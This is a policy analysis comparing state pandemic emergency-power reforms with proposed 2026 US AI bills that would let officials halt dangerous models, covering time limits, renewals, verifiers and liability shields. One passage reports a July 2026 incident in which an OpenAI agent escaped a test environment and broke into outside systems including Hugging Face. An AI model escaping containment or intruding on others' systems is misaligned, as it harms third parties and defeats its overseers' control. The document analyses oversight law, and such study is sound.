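The legislature's court victory left Michigan as the only state without a declared COVID-19 emergency, the Maine Policy Institute noted, but it did not end the restrictions. The state health department used its ordinary powers over epidemics to require masks in schools. The statute granting those powers had no 28-day limit, so officials could still issue some of the orders they had issued under the emergency.

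Wisconsin's legislature had more success because it challenged the health department directly. In May 2020 the state supreme court struck down the department's stay-at-home order, mainly because officials had not followed rulemaking procedure. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law institute at Harvard, notes that the case did not concern the governor's own emergency powers. Litigants filed about 1,000 lawsuits against state pandemic measures, and Schwab identifies Michigan's as the only one that permanently took emergency powers away from a governor.

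Nobody appears to have compared the speed, strictness or results of the response in states that used model-act provisions with those in states that used disaster laws. The comparison would be hard because most states issued similar orders within weeks and politics affected what came next. *Associations between governor political affiliation and COVID-19 cases and deaths* cites research that found Republican governors were slower to issue stay-at-home orders and Democratic governors kept theirs longer. A difference in death rates could therefore reflect the governor's party or residents' behavior rather than the wording of a statute.

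Hodge and colleagues cite a study in which case rates fell faster over three weeks in the 2,647 counties with stay-at-home orders than in the 368 counties without them. That supports having the power to issue such orders, but it doesn't show that one kind of law is better than another.

### Renewals and absent legislatures

In 2020, many emergency laws set an expiry date for emergencies, but governors could often renew them on their own. The legal scholar Kelly Deere observed that almost all fifty states were still under a state of emergency at the start of 2021, more than nine months after the first declarations.

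In June 2020 both houses of Pennsylvania's legislature passed a resolution to end the state's COVID-19 emergency, and Governor Tom Wolf claimed the right to veto it, as Reason's *The Lockdown Showdown* (2022) recounts. The state supreme court agreed with him in *Wolf v. Scarnati*, holding that the state constitution required legislators to send him the resolution. As with the National Emergencies Act after *INS v. Chadha*, ending the emergency against the governor's wishes therefore took a two-thirds vote in each house.

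Elsewhere legislators could not vote, because they were out of session and only the governor could call them back. In 2020 Kentucky's supreme court gave this as a reason for upholding the governor's powers, calling it "impractical, if not impossible" for a part-time legislature to take the lead in an emergency. In November 2022 Idaho's voters let legislators call themselves into session if 60 percent of each chamber asks for it. Voters in Arkansas and Kentucky rejected similar proposals.

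### The new limits

The Center for Public Health Law Research at Temple University counted the states with new laws limiting emergency orders by governors or state health officials. It found 11 in June 2021 and 19 by November 5, as Medical Xpress (2021) reported. By May 20, 2022, the Center for Public Health Law Research (2022) counted 21.

The Petrie-Flom Center (2023) reports a broader count, which also covered limits on local officials, of 65 laws in 25 states between January 2021 and May 2022. Another 17 laws in 12 states strengthened public health in some way. *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority* reports that the pace then slowed, from 191 new laws of all kinds on emergency health powers in that period to 42, most commonly on vaccines, in the next 17 months.

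Schwab gives the most recent figure for governors alone. He lists 15 states whose legislatures reduced the governor's emergency powers, plus Michigan. Together, these 16 states have about 43 percent of the US population. His list is probably too short, because it leaves out Wyoming, Arizona and Virginia, although he cites new time limits in all three.

The table gives examples from Schwab, from Route Fifty's *These 8 States Passed Legislation to Limit Public Health Officials’ Authority* (2021) and from two of the acts, the Arkansas General Assembly's *SB379* (2021) and the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 195* (2021).

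| Kind of limit | State | Rule enacted in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Montana | An emergency ends after 21 days unless both chambers extend it |
| Length | Ohio | A health emergency ends after 90 days unless the legislature extends it |
| Length | Arkansas | The governor can renew a statewide health emergency every 60 days unless a legislative council votes to refuse |
| Repeat declarations | Utah | The governor needs exigent circumstances to declare a new emergency over the same disaster |
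| Legislative veto | Kansas | A council of legislators can revoke the governor's orders |
| Religion | Indiana | Officials cannot restrict religious services more than other essential services |
| Businesses | Montana | Local governments cannot restrict access to businesses |

Some of the wording came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), the conservative group that had tracked the 2001 model act. In January 2021 ALEC published a model law, the *Emergency Power Limitation Act*, that would let courts strike down emergency orders not narrowly tailored to a compelling health or safety purpose. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *New State Laws Hamstring Public Health Officials* (2021) reports that researchers found the model law's language in bills in more than a dozen states.

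Republican legislators fought Democratic governors in Pennsylvania, Kentucky and Kansas, but legislatures also limited the powers of governors from their own party. Route Fifty's *The States With New Restrictions on Public Health Emergency Powers* (2021) names ten states that limited governors' health orders in the first half of 2021. Republicans held both the governorship and the legislature in six of them, and Democrats held both in New York and New Jersey. New York's legislators were taking back special powers they had given Governor Cuomo a year earlier. In only two of the ten states did the governor face a legislature run by the other party, which the governor's veto power partly explains. *An evaluation of North Carolina science advice on COVID-19 pandemic response* describes how the Democratic governor's veto hampered Republican legislators' attempts to limit emergency powers, which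 they argued were meant for events like hurricanes.

### Pennsylvania and Kentucky

After losing in court, Pennsylvania's Republican legislators turned to constitutional amendments, which the governor cannot veto. They passed two proposals, each in two successive sessions, and put them to the voters on May 18, 2021. One amendment ends a disaster emergency after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The other lets a majority of both houses end an emergency without the governor's agreement. Voters approved each by about 52 percent to 48, and the legislature soon used its new power to end the COVID-19 emergency.

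Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania and a critic of the amendments, reasonably objects that the vote took place in a municipal primary, when turnout is usually low. Still, voters seem to have distinguished between the ballot questions, since an amendment on racial equality on the same ballot won 72 percent.

Kentucky's legislature passed its laws in early 2021 over Governor Andy Beshear's veto. They ended an emergency after 30 days unless legislators extended it, let legislators end one at any time, and required the attorney general's approval before the governor could suspend a statute. They also let businesses stay open if those businesses followed the "least restrictive" federal guidelines. Beshear sued, and a lower court blocked parts of the laws, but the state supreme court let them take effect in August 2021, during the Delta wave.

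Beshear then had to call a special session to keep the emergency in force. In September, legislators took only days to extend it to January 2022 and end the statewide mask rule for schools. So a part-time legislature could act quickly once it met. Opinions of the decision depend on views about masks in schools, but voters knew the legislature had made it.

### The 2023 model act

The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states to draft model legislation, responded by approving a Model Public-Health Emergency Authority Act in July 2023, according to its *ULC 2023 Annual Meeting Highlights* (2023). The new act gives governors a list of specific powers and a general power to issue orders, and requires them to explain themselves more than the 2001 act did.

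| | 2001 model act | 2023 model act |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | By the governor, without limit | By the governor, for as long as the emergency lasts |
| Repeat declarations | No bar | None for at least 15 days after a similar declaration expires |
| Legislature | A majority can end the emergency if it finds the danger absent | No special power to end it |
| Courts | No procedure for challenging a declaration | A right to seek review of declarations and orders |

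The drafters left out a legislative veto partly because many state constitutions require legislators to send such measures to the governor, as Pennsylvania's did in 2020. Legislators can still pass an ordinary law, but the governor can veto it. This is a surprisingly weak check for a statute written in reaction to 2020. Slides from Saint Louis University describe court review as a "safety valve" that should make legislatures less likely to repeal the powers altogether.

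Paul Diller, in *Governors Slightly More Bound*, calls the act a disappointment because governors could still rule indefinitely and evade its procedural requirements fairly easily. Schwab thinks it restrains them too much. He expects the requirement that a declaration be "rationally based on evidence" to invite lawsuits, and he notes that the 15-day bar would apply even to a governor who missed a renewal deadline by mistake. Such mistakes happen, as the apparent lapse in the federal opioid emergency in January 2020 suggests. No state has adopted the act, and Schwab reports that no bill to adopt it has been introduced in any legislature.

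### Accountability against speed

The case for the reforms is strongest in states such as Pennsylvania, where the governor could renew an emergency alone and veto any attempt to end it. A law designed for floods had let the governor decide for more than a year which businesses could open, against the wishes of a majority in both houses. Even Schwab accepts that much of the legislators' concern was well founded.

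His main objection is practical. Most of the new time limits cover every kind of disaster, and most state legislatures are part-time. He imagines a Montana wildfire still burning on day 21 while legislators who work as ranchers and shop owners try to assemble a quorum. If a declaration lapses, federal disaster aid may stall, because FEMA in practice expects a state to have one in force. These worries are plausible but hypothetical, and he acknowledges that researchers have not yet tested whether such harm has occurred.

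*COVID-19 Mortality Rates were Higher in States that Limited Governments* (Zhang, Warner and Meredith, 2023) is the closest thing to a test of these laws' effects. It found that states which limited emergency health powers had higher COVID-19 death rates, and that states under unified Republican control were more likely to pass such limits. The states that passed limits differed in other ways that affect deaths, including vaccination rates, so the study cannot establish that the limits caused any deaths. In 2022, the Center for Public Health Law Research found no evaluations of the laws' effects.

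Short time limits do the most damage when an emergency ends unless legislators act, as in Montana. In Arkansas the governor can renew a health emergency without legislators' approval, though they can stop it. If a law on halting AI development followed Montana's rule, a company could restart a dangerous training run because legislators had failed to meet. Under Arkansas's rule, the halt would continue if the governor renewed it, unless legislators voted to end it.

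Bans on particular measures are harder to defend than time limits. A legislature voting on an extension can consider the current disease. A rule against closing businesses reflects a judgment about COVID-19, but it will still apply to a virus with a much higher fatality rate unless legislators repeal it in time. Officials would have to look for other powers, as Michigan's did, and Deere's *Doing More With Less* discusses how they might. But they would lose time, and courts might not agree that they had those powers.

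Some states chose milder checks. A Colorado law passed in July 2020 requires the governor to brief legislators regularly during an emergency. Schwab proposes that legislatures convene automatically when a governor declares an emergency. He offers this as an alternative to letting them end emergencies early, but it would also remove the main practical objection to making them vote on extensions.

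## Emergency powers in AI proposals of 2024 to 2026 compared with the pandemic statutes

Several bills proposed in Congress in 2026 would let a federal official order a company to stop developing, running or releasing an AI model. None has become law. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, sets out such a power in detail. Like section 319, it has a 90-day limit and allows unlimited renewals, but it requires much more from the official at each renewal than HHS had to provide during the pandemic.

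### Proposals that include a halt power

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills on advanced AI as of early December 2026: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

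The table covers two of these bills and two from July. One of the July bills is the original FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced with Trahan and which had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The other is the AI Kill Switch Act, described in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

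| Proposal | Who decides | What the government could stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | Development, deployment or internal use | On finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Department of Homeland Security, consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Operation of a model, by slowing it or shutting it down | When a system could cause catastrophic harm |
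| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Secretary of Commerce | Release, and more through emergency halt orders | When a model seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency orders require "serious and immediate danger" |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Release | Until the government approves the model |

The wording on emergency orders in the SAFE AI Act comes from *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the Act's sponsors.

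The Kill Switch Act would also make companies build the technical means to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). California's legislature passed a similar shutdown requirement in SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Under a requirement like this, companies do some of the preparation before an emergency starts. In April 2020, by contrast, the CDC had to give cruise lines a week to put response plans into effect while people on board were already sick.

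Other proposals put testing or a ban first. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program within 90 days and would fine companies at least $1 million a day for not complying, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Congress would receive a recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy was preparing his own kill switch bill and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Neither proposal had a timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

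The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would set up a licensing system instead of a standby power. A standby power lets a company carry on until an official finds a danger, while a licensing system makes it wait for approval. If the agency is slow, a dangerous model keeps running under a standby power, and a harmless one sits unused under licensing. Hospital laboratories that wanted to use their own COVID-19 tests faced this kind of approval delay in February 2020.

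A license for release also does not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) notes that one of the two models the agent used was an internal prototype. The July FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, and the SAFE AI draft would have government evaluators test models before companies deploy them internally.

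Most of the SAFE AI draft would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately. For more than a year, the Secretary could stop a model but would probably lack the standards and evaluators to decide when it could restart. Cruise lines faced a similar gap when they waited six months for the CDC's instructions on simulated voyages.

The SAFE AI draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal AI testing body, slow development without stopping it. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to effectively ban fully automated AI research. They present it as part of the ordinary rules, not as an emergency measure, so it might have no expiration date.

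The three December bills would leave stronger state laws in place. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from requiring developers, on grounds of catastrophic risk, to get outside approval for a release. If Congress had displaced state health law in this way before 2020, almost no official could have ordered a restaurant to close, since federal officials had no such power.

### How an order would work under the July FRONTIER Act

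U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies its emergency power to any developer of a "frontier model", which the sponsors define as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
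2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner.
4. Before it lapses, the Secretary can replace it with a final order that lasts 90 days. This requires a written finding with facts and reasons.
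5. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but must make a new finding each time.
6. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer has met the conditions stated in it or the danger has passed. If the developer applies to have it lifted, the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

A company that disobeyed would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over a 90-day order. The largest developers might be able to afford that. But anyone who willfully violated an order, or directed others to, could also go to prison for up to 10 years.

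The next table compares this power with section 319, which has the same 90-day period, and section 361, which the CDC used to stop cruise ships. "Blank" means the statute does not address the point.

| | July FRONTIER Act | Section 319 | Section 361 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "present or impending" risk of certain catastrophes | A public health emergency, which the law does not define | An official's judgment that a measure is necessary to stop disease from entering the country or spreading between states |
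| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting an Under Secretary for AI Security | HHS Secretary, after consulting health officials | CDC director |
| First action allowed | A provisional halt, before the full finding | Grants, contracts and relaxed rules | Inspection, disinfection and "other measures" |
| Duration | 45 days, then 90 | 90 days | Blank |
| Renewal | On current facts, without limit | On "the same or additional facts", without limit | Blank |
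| Review | Agency hearing; courts for final orders; notice to Congress within three days | Notice to Congress within 48 hours; blank on courts | Blank |
| Restart conditions | Stated in each order | None needed, because it stops nothing | Blank |

The FRONTIER Act's biggest improvement on section 319 is its standard for renewal. HHS Secretaries repeatedly renewed the COVID-19 emergency in almost the same words. Under the FRONTIER Act, a renewal would have to rest on "the facts as they exist at the time of renewal", and a Commerce Secretary who reused old wording would run a real risk of a court setting the renewal aside as arbitrary. But nobody outside the department has to agree to a renewal, and Congress only gets a notice and a report every six months. A halt could still last for years if the findings held up in court.

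Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If the provisional order lapsed and no final order followed, apparently no court could ever decide whether the Secretary had complied with the act. A person quarantined under the 2001 model health act would normally get a court hearing within 15 days, while a halted AI company would get a hearing within 40 days, possibly before an officer whom the Secretary had chosen. Forty-five days without a judge is a long time for a business to be shut down, though waiting is much worse for someone who is locked up.

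The public might never hear about a provisional order, because the Secretary must send it to committees of Congress but is only required to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

An earlier version of the proposal would have involved a judge sooner. If an outside verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. That protects companies better, but an AI model could do serious damage before the judge ruled. The model health act's rule for urgent quarantines would suit AI better than either version, because it lets officials act at once but requires them to go to court within 10 days.

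The FRONTIER Act would send all challenges under it to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. That would avoid conflicting rulings like those that judges there and in Louisiana issued on the Title 42 border expulsions.

### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident also has to involve one of the following:

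- help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon,
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight, or
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

This standard is less objective than its numbers make it look, because they describe harm that has not happened. Someone has to estimate how many people a model might hurt, and experts will disagree about that far more than about a count of hospital patients in a public health emergency. The single-incident rule also leaves out harm that builds up slowly, such as thousands of small thefts that together cost billions.

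It is unclear whether OpenAI's July incident would have met the test. An agent that breaks into other companies' systems fits the conduct described. But the Secretary would also have had to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at a software platform does not obviously threaten either.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than one would expect. A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary halt any model with a dangerous enough capability. Other clauses suggest that the drafters meant something narrower. For example, the Secretary can skip advance notice when the "imminence" of the risk leaves no time for it, which makes sense only if some imminent risks leave more time than others.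 Supporters such as the Foundation for American Innovation also read the bill narrowly, arguing that it would have the Commerce Department "intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Congress could settle the matter by requiring that the harm be likely within a stated number of months.

### One order under three time limits

If the Secretary orders a company to stop training a model, the order lapses at the end of its term unless the Secretary renews it for another term of the same length.

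| | 30-day limit | 90-day limit | One-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary must first decide by | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 365 |
| Renewals needed to keep the halt in force for a year | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| If nobody renews, training can resume on | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 365 |
| If the danger ends on day 40 and nobody lifts the order early, the halt continues for | 20 more days | 50 more days | 325 more days |

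The short limit protects the company from an order that is no longer justified, but the long limit is safer for the public because an official may forget to renew. The bottom row matters less if the official must lift the order once the danger is over, as the FRONTIER Act requires. But the company may then have to prove that the danger has passed, whereas with an expiration date the official must prove that it continues.

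Suppose an order halting training lapsed unless Congress voted to extend it, as emergencies in Montana now do without a vote of the state legislature. A 30-day limit would then require a dozen votes a year, some during recesses, and a missed vote would let training resume. If the Secretary could renew the order alone, the halt would continue unless Congress voted to stop it. The second rule is safer for a danger that could kill many people, though Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to end the halt.

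The FRONTIER Act has a more complicated schedule. If the developer requested a hearing on day 10, the Secretary would have until day 40 to decide and would then have to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed on day 45. A final order issued on day 44 would run until day 134. Three renewals could then extend the halt to day 404.

The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order against similar activity unless the facts are "materially different". So a Secretary who missed the deadline for a final order by a day would apparently have to let the company resume, however dangerous the model was, until the facts changed materially. The same would happen if a final order lapsed by mistake.

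The rule rightly stops a Secretary from issuing one provisional order after another, the way Governor Whitmer declared a new emergency in Michigan on the day the old one ended. But officials sometimes miss deadlines, as HHS apparently did with the opioid emergency in 2020. A grace period of a few days for late signatures would fix this problem and still prevent a series of provisional orders.

### When the evidence is inside one company

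Many people can observe an outbreak. The cruise line that ran the Diamond Princess, for example, could not have kept the outbreak on board secret for long. But evidence that an AI model is dangerous may exist only in its developer's test results and logs.

In the July incident, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agent had done it, during an evaluation for which the company had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards. For those five days, the public knew about the attack but not which model an official might need to stop.

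The bills address this by giving outsiders more direct access to the evidence. Under the July FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" with access to their records at any time. If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside the companies. In September, Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

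The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would cover only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Secretary could also halt a smaller developer's model, but would rely mostly on that developer's incident reports to learn of a problem.

The verifiers' legal protection comes from pandemic law. People could sue a licensed verifier over an assessment only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and the bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act. A verifier that carelessly missed an obvious danger would owe the victims nothing, though the risk of losing its license gives it some reason to be careful. The argument for protecting vaccine makers was that they could not foresee rare side effects, and it applies poorly to an organization whose job is to find dangers.

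A government office also needs enough people to act on what it learns. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* warned that a proposed requirement to test models before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a related complaint in its title. The federal compensation program for vaccine injuries also had too few staff in 2021.

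Deciding when to lift restrictions may be harder for AI than for a disease. Health officials could count infections while restrictions were in force and see whether they were falling. Once a company stops running a model, there are no new incidents to count, so the evidence has to come from tests. The July bill allows for such tests because the Secretary can restrict some uses of a model and leave others open. An order could ban customers from using a model but let researchers study it in isolation, much as the CDC let cruise lines sail with volunteers before they sold tickets.

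### Whom an order can reach

The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier labs, even fewer than the cruise operators the CDC dealt with in 2020, so an official could know each lab well. A halt could also work faster than a quarantine, because infected people stay contagious for days, while a company can stop running a model within minutes if it controls every copy.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, an order against a model would also apply to fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of it, and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Without this clause, a company could make a small change to a halted model and release it under a new name.

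But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them. Someone with no connection to the developer who had already downloaded the model's weights could keep using them under the order. To prevent that, the Secretary would have to act before release, when the evidence of danger is probably weakest.

The bill covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so a foreign company that sells to Americans could receive an order. The government might block its sales in the United States, but an American court would have little power over a training run in another country.

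### Creating the power in advance

The best argument for a statutory power is that the government already influences releases without one. An informal request needs no published finding or end date, and it gives the company nothing to appeal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it limited access to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to company statements reproduced by the Center for American Progress. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act in effect makes the administration's current approach official.

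The July FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order issued any other way. This rule is useful, and the pandemic statutes lacked it. However, an official could give another reason for an order, such as ordinary national security, and a company that wants government contracts may agree to an unenforceable request.

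The time Congress takes to act is another reason to legislate early. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* described as fast for Congress. A provisional order would expire in less time than that, and the bill had still only reached committee.

One objection is that officials would misuse the power. An order under the July bill names a particular developer and model, and the bill does not require the Secretary to treat an equally dangerous rival the same way. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but appoints that person and can ignore the advice. The hearing, the written reasons and the possibility of a lawsuit answer this objection well when a halt lasts for months, but less well in the first 45 days, when a halt could ruin a product launch before any judge had looked at the evidence. Letting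 a court review provisional orders after about two weeks would remove much of this worry.

The objection that such laws entrench the largest companies is more plausible for a license than for a halt power, since a big company can more easily pay for the approval process and wait for a decision. The July FRONTIER Act's verification requirement applies only to very large developers, so if anything it favors their smaller competitors. A halt could still hurt a small developer more, because it may have only one model to sell. The Secretary could reduce that harm by restricting only the dangerous uses, which the bill permits but does not require.

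## Liability protection for AI developers and cloud providers that obey a halt order

A company that obeys a halt order will usually have to break contracts with its customers, and people who have never dealt with the company may be hurt when a service they depend on stops. A compliance shield protects someone who obeys a government order from liability for the harm that obeying causes. Federal law already has several, which Congress wrote with factories, banks and telephone companies in mind. Each applies only to orders under its own statute, so a company that obeyed an order under a new AI law would need a shield in that law or would have to rely on ordinary legal defenses.

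### Who could sue

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce orders a developer to stop training and running a model, and orders the cloud provider that rents it computing power to cut it off. Several kinds of lawsuit could follow:

- Customers who had paid to use the model could sue the developer for breach of contract.
- The developer could sue the cloud provider for suspending computing power it had paid for.
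- People injured when a service stopped could sue either company for negligence.
- Investors could sue the developer, most likely for hiding the danger or the order.

Contract law would already defeat many claims for breach of contract against companies that obey a halt order. Most commercial contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when a listed event outside its control prevents it from performing, and the list usually includes government orders. Without such a clause, a court can still excuse a party if an order makes performance illegal or impracticable. The Uniform Commercial Code, which states have adopted for sales of goods, excuses a seller who obeys a government order in good faith "whether or not it later proves to be invalid". A court could apply the same rule by analogy to renting out computing power, which is not a sale of goods.

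These defenses protect the cloud provider better than the developer, because a party generally cannot rely on an event caused by its own fault. A customer could argue that the developer caused the halt order by skipping safety tests.

Contract defenses don't apply when the injured person has no contract with the company. But a valid federal order overrides a conflicting duty under state law, and a company should not have to pay damages merely for doing what the order required. It could still be liable for shutting down carelessly.

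Investors' suits would mostly depend on what the company told them. Because provisional orders under the July FRONTIER Act could stay unpublished, the government could stop a listed company's main product for weeks before shareholders learned of it. A liability shield should not protect a company that misleads shareholders during that time.

Liability protection therefore matters most when a court later finds the order invalid, when the order is unclear about how much to shut down, or when the company makes a mistake in carrying it out. It can also end a lawsuit earlier and more cheaply.

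### The difference from the PREP Act

Congress offered immunity in the PREP Act to persuade companies to do something they could lawfully refuse. A company that receives a halt order cannot lawfully refuse, and would face heavy penalties if it disobeyed. The argument that nobody will cooperate without immunity is therefore much weaker for halt orders. Cruise lines obeyed the CDC in 2020 although section 361 gave them neither immunity nor compensation.

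A better argument for a liability shield is that it could reduce delay. A company that faces fines for disobeying a halt order and lawsuits for obeying it may spend the first hours consulting lawyers, and a dangerous AI system could do a lot of damage in that time.

### Section 707 of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. A factory that does so may deliver late to its other customers. Section 707, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, protects it from damages or penalties for any act or failure to act that results directly or indirectly from obeying an order under the Act. The protection applies even if a court later rules the order invalid, and the text does not require good faith.

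The main case on its meaning is the Supreme Court's *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). In the 1960s two chemical companies, Hercules and Thompson, made the defoliant Agent Orange for the military. The government prescribed the formula and told them to mark the drums with only an orange band, without describing the contents. Thompson argued that the government had forced it to produce the chemical under threat of fines.

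Vietnam veterans later sued nine manufacturers, alleging that a toxic byproduct had made them ill. In May 1984, hours before trial, the manufacturers agreed to a $180 million settlement. Hercules paid about $18.8 million and Thompson about $3.1 million, and together they spent more than $9 million on their defense. Both companies then sued the government to recover their money.

The Supreme Court ruled against them, with two justices dissenting. Its reasoning on Thompson's claim that the government had promised to cover its losses ran as follows:

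1. The contracts contained no express promise to repay the companies, so Thompson had to show that both sides had tacitly agreed to one.
2. A federal contracting officer was unlikely to have agreed, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated.
3. Congress had passed separate, detailed laws that let officials promise repayment in particular fields, such as nuclear accidents. Those laws would be pointless if courts readily found implied promises.
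4. Section 707 did not fill the gap, because it provides "immunity, not indemnity". It gives a company a defense in court, but does not make the government pay if the company loses or settles.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought the companies should have a chance to prove an implied promise. The companies alleged that the government had known about dangers it did not disclose, so they could not have charged a price that covered the risk. The majority responded to their fairness argument by noting that the injured veterans could not recover from the government either. That is a reason to compensate the veterans, but it does not justify leaving the cost with a company that the government had compelled to produce the chemical.

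The manufacturers might have won at trial. Nearly 300 veterans rejected the settlement and sued separately, and an appeals court ruled against them because the companies had been working for the government. But the law on that defense was unsettled in 1984, and settling was a reasonable way to avoid a huge loss. An AI company would face the same choice if courts had not tested its liability protection, so a clear provision with an early ruling on immunity may be more useful to it than a broad but vague one.

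Section 707 is vague about whose claims it bars. The Justice Department argued in *Hercules* that it protects a company only from claims by customers whose orders the government's order displaced or delayed. The appeals court had read it similarly, and the Supreme Court declined to decide the question. If Congress copied the wording into an AI law, a cloud provider that obeyed a halt order would have a good defense against the developer it cut off, but it might have none against a patient injured by the shutdown.

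Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress extends it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the latest extension was part of a stopgap funding law signed in September. The extension runs only to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Section 707 is one of the few provisions that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). This makes sense because people may sue years after the power behind an order has lapsed.

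The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to stopping AI development, because its orders mainly require companies to put government work first. A bill to renew the Act until 2031 would also let the president issue these orders only during a declared national emergency, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act or a section 319 public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

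### The good-faith clause in the sanctions law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president restrict dealings with foreign countries and their nationals during a declared emergency, and it is the basis for most US economic sanctions. The law has no expiration date. Under 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(3), a person is not liable for anything done "in good faith" in reliance on the law or on a regulation, instruction or direction under it. Compliance is also a "full acquittance and discharge" of the obligation concerned. A president could probably use the law to stop a cloud provider from renting chips to a particular foreign developer, and the provider would then have this protection.

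Courts have read the clause generously. *Nia v. Bank of America, N.A.* (VanDyke, 2026) concerned Mohammad Nia, an Iranian citizen living in the United States whose credit card account the bank had closed. Sanctions rules barred banks from serving people ordinarily resident in Iran. The bank went further and made Iranian citizens in the United States prove periodically where they lived. Its letters to Nia wrongly listed an immigration form as permanent proof. He sent the form, the bank later refused it, and he sued for discrimination.

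The Ninth Circuit ruled for the bank in April 2026. It held that the liability protection covers reasonable steps to comply with the rules as well as acts the rules require. Treasury guidance had let banks treat citizenship as a risk factor. The mistake in the letters did not show bad faith. The bank had served 67,000 Iranian citizens since 2016, and Nia could point to only seven complaints to a federal regulator.

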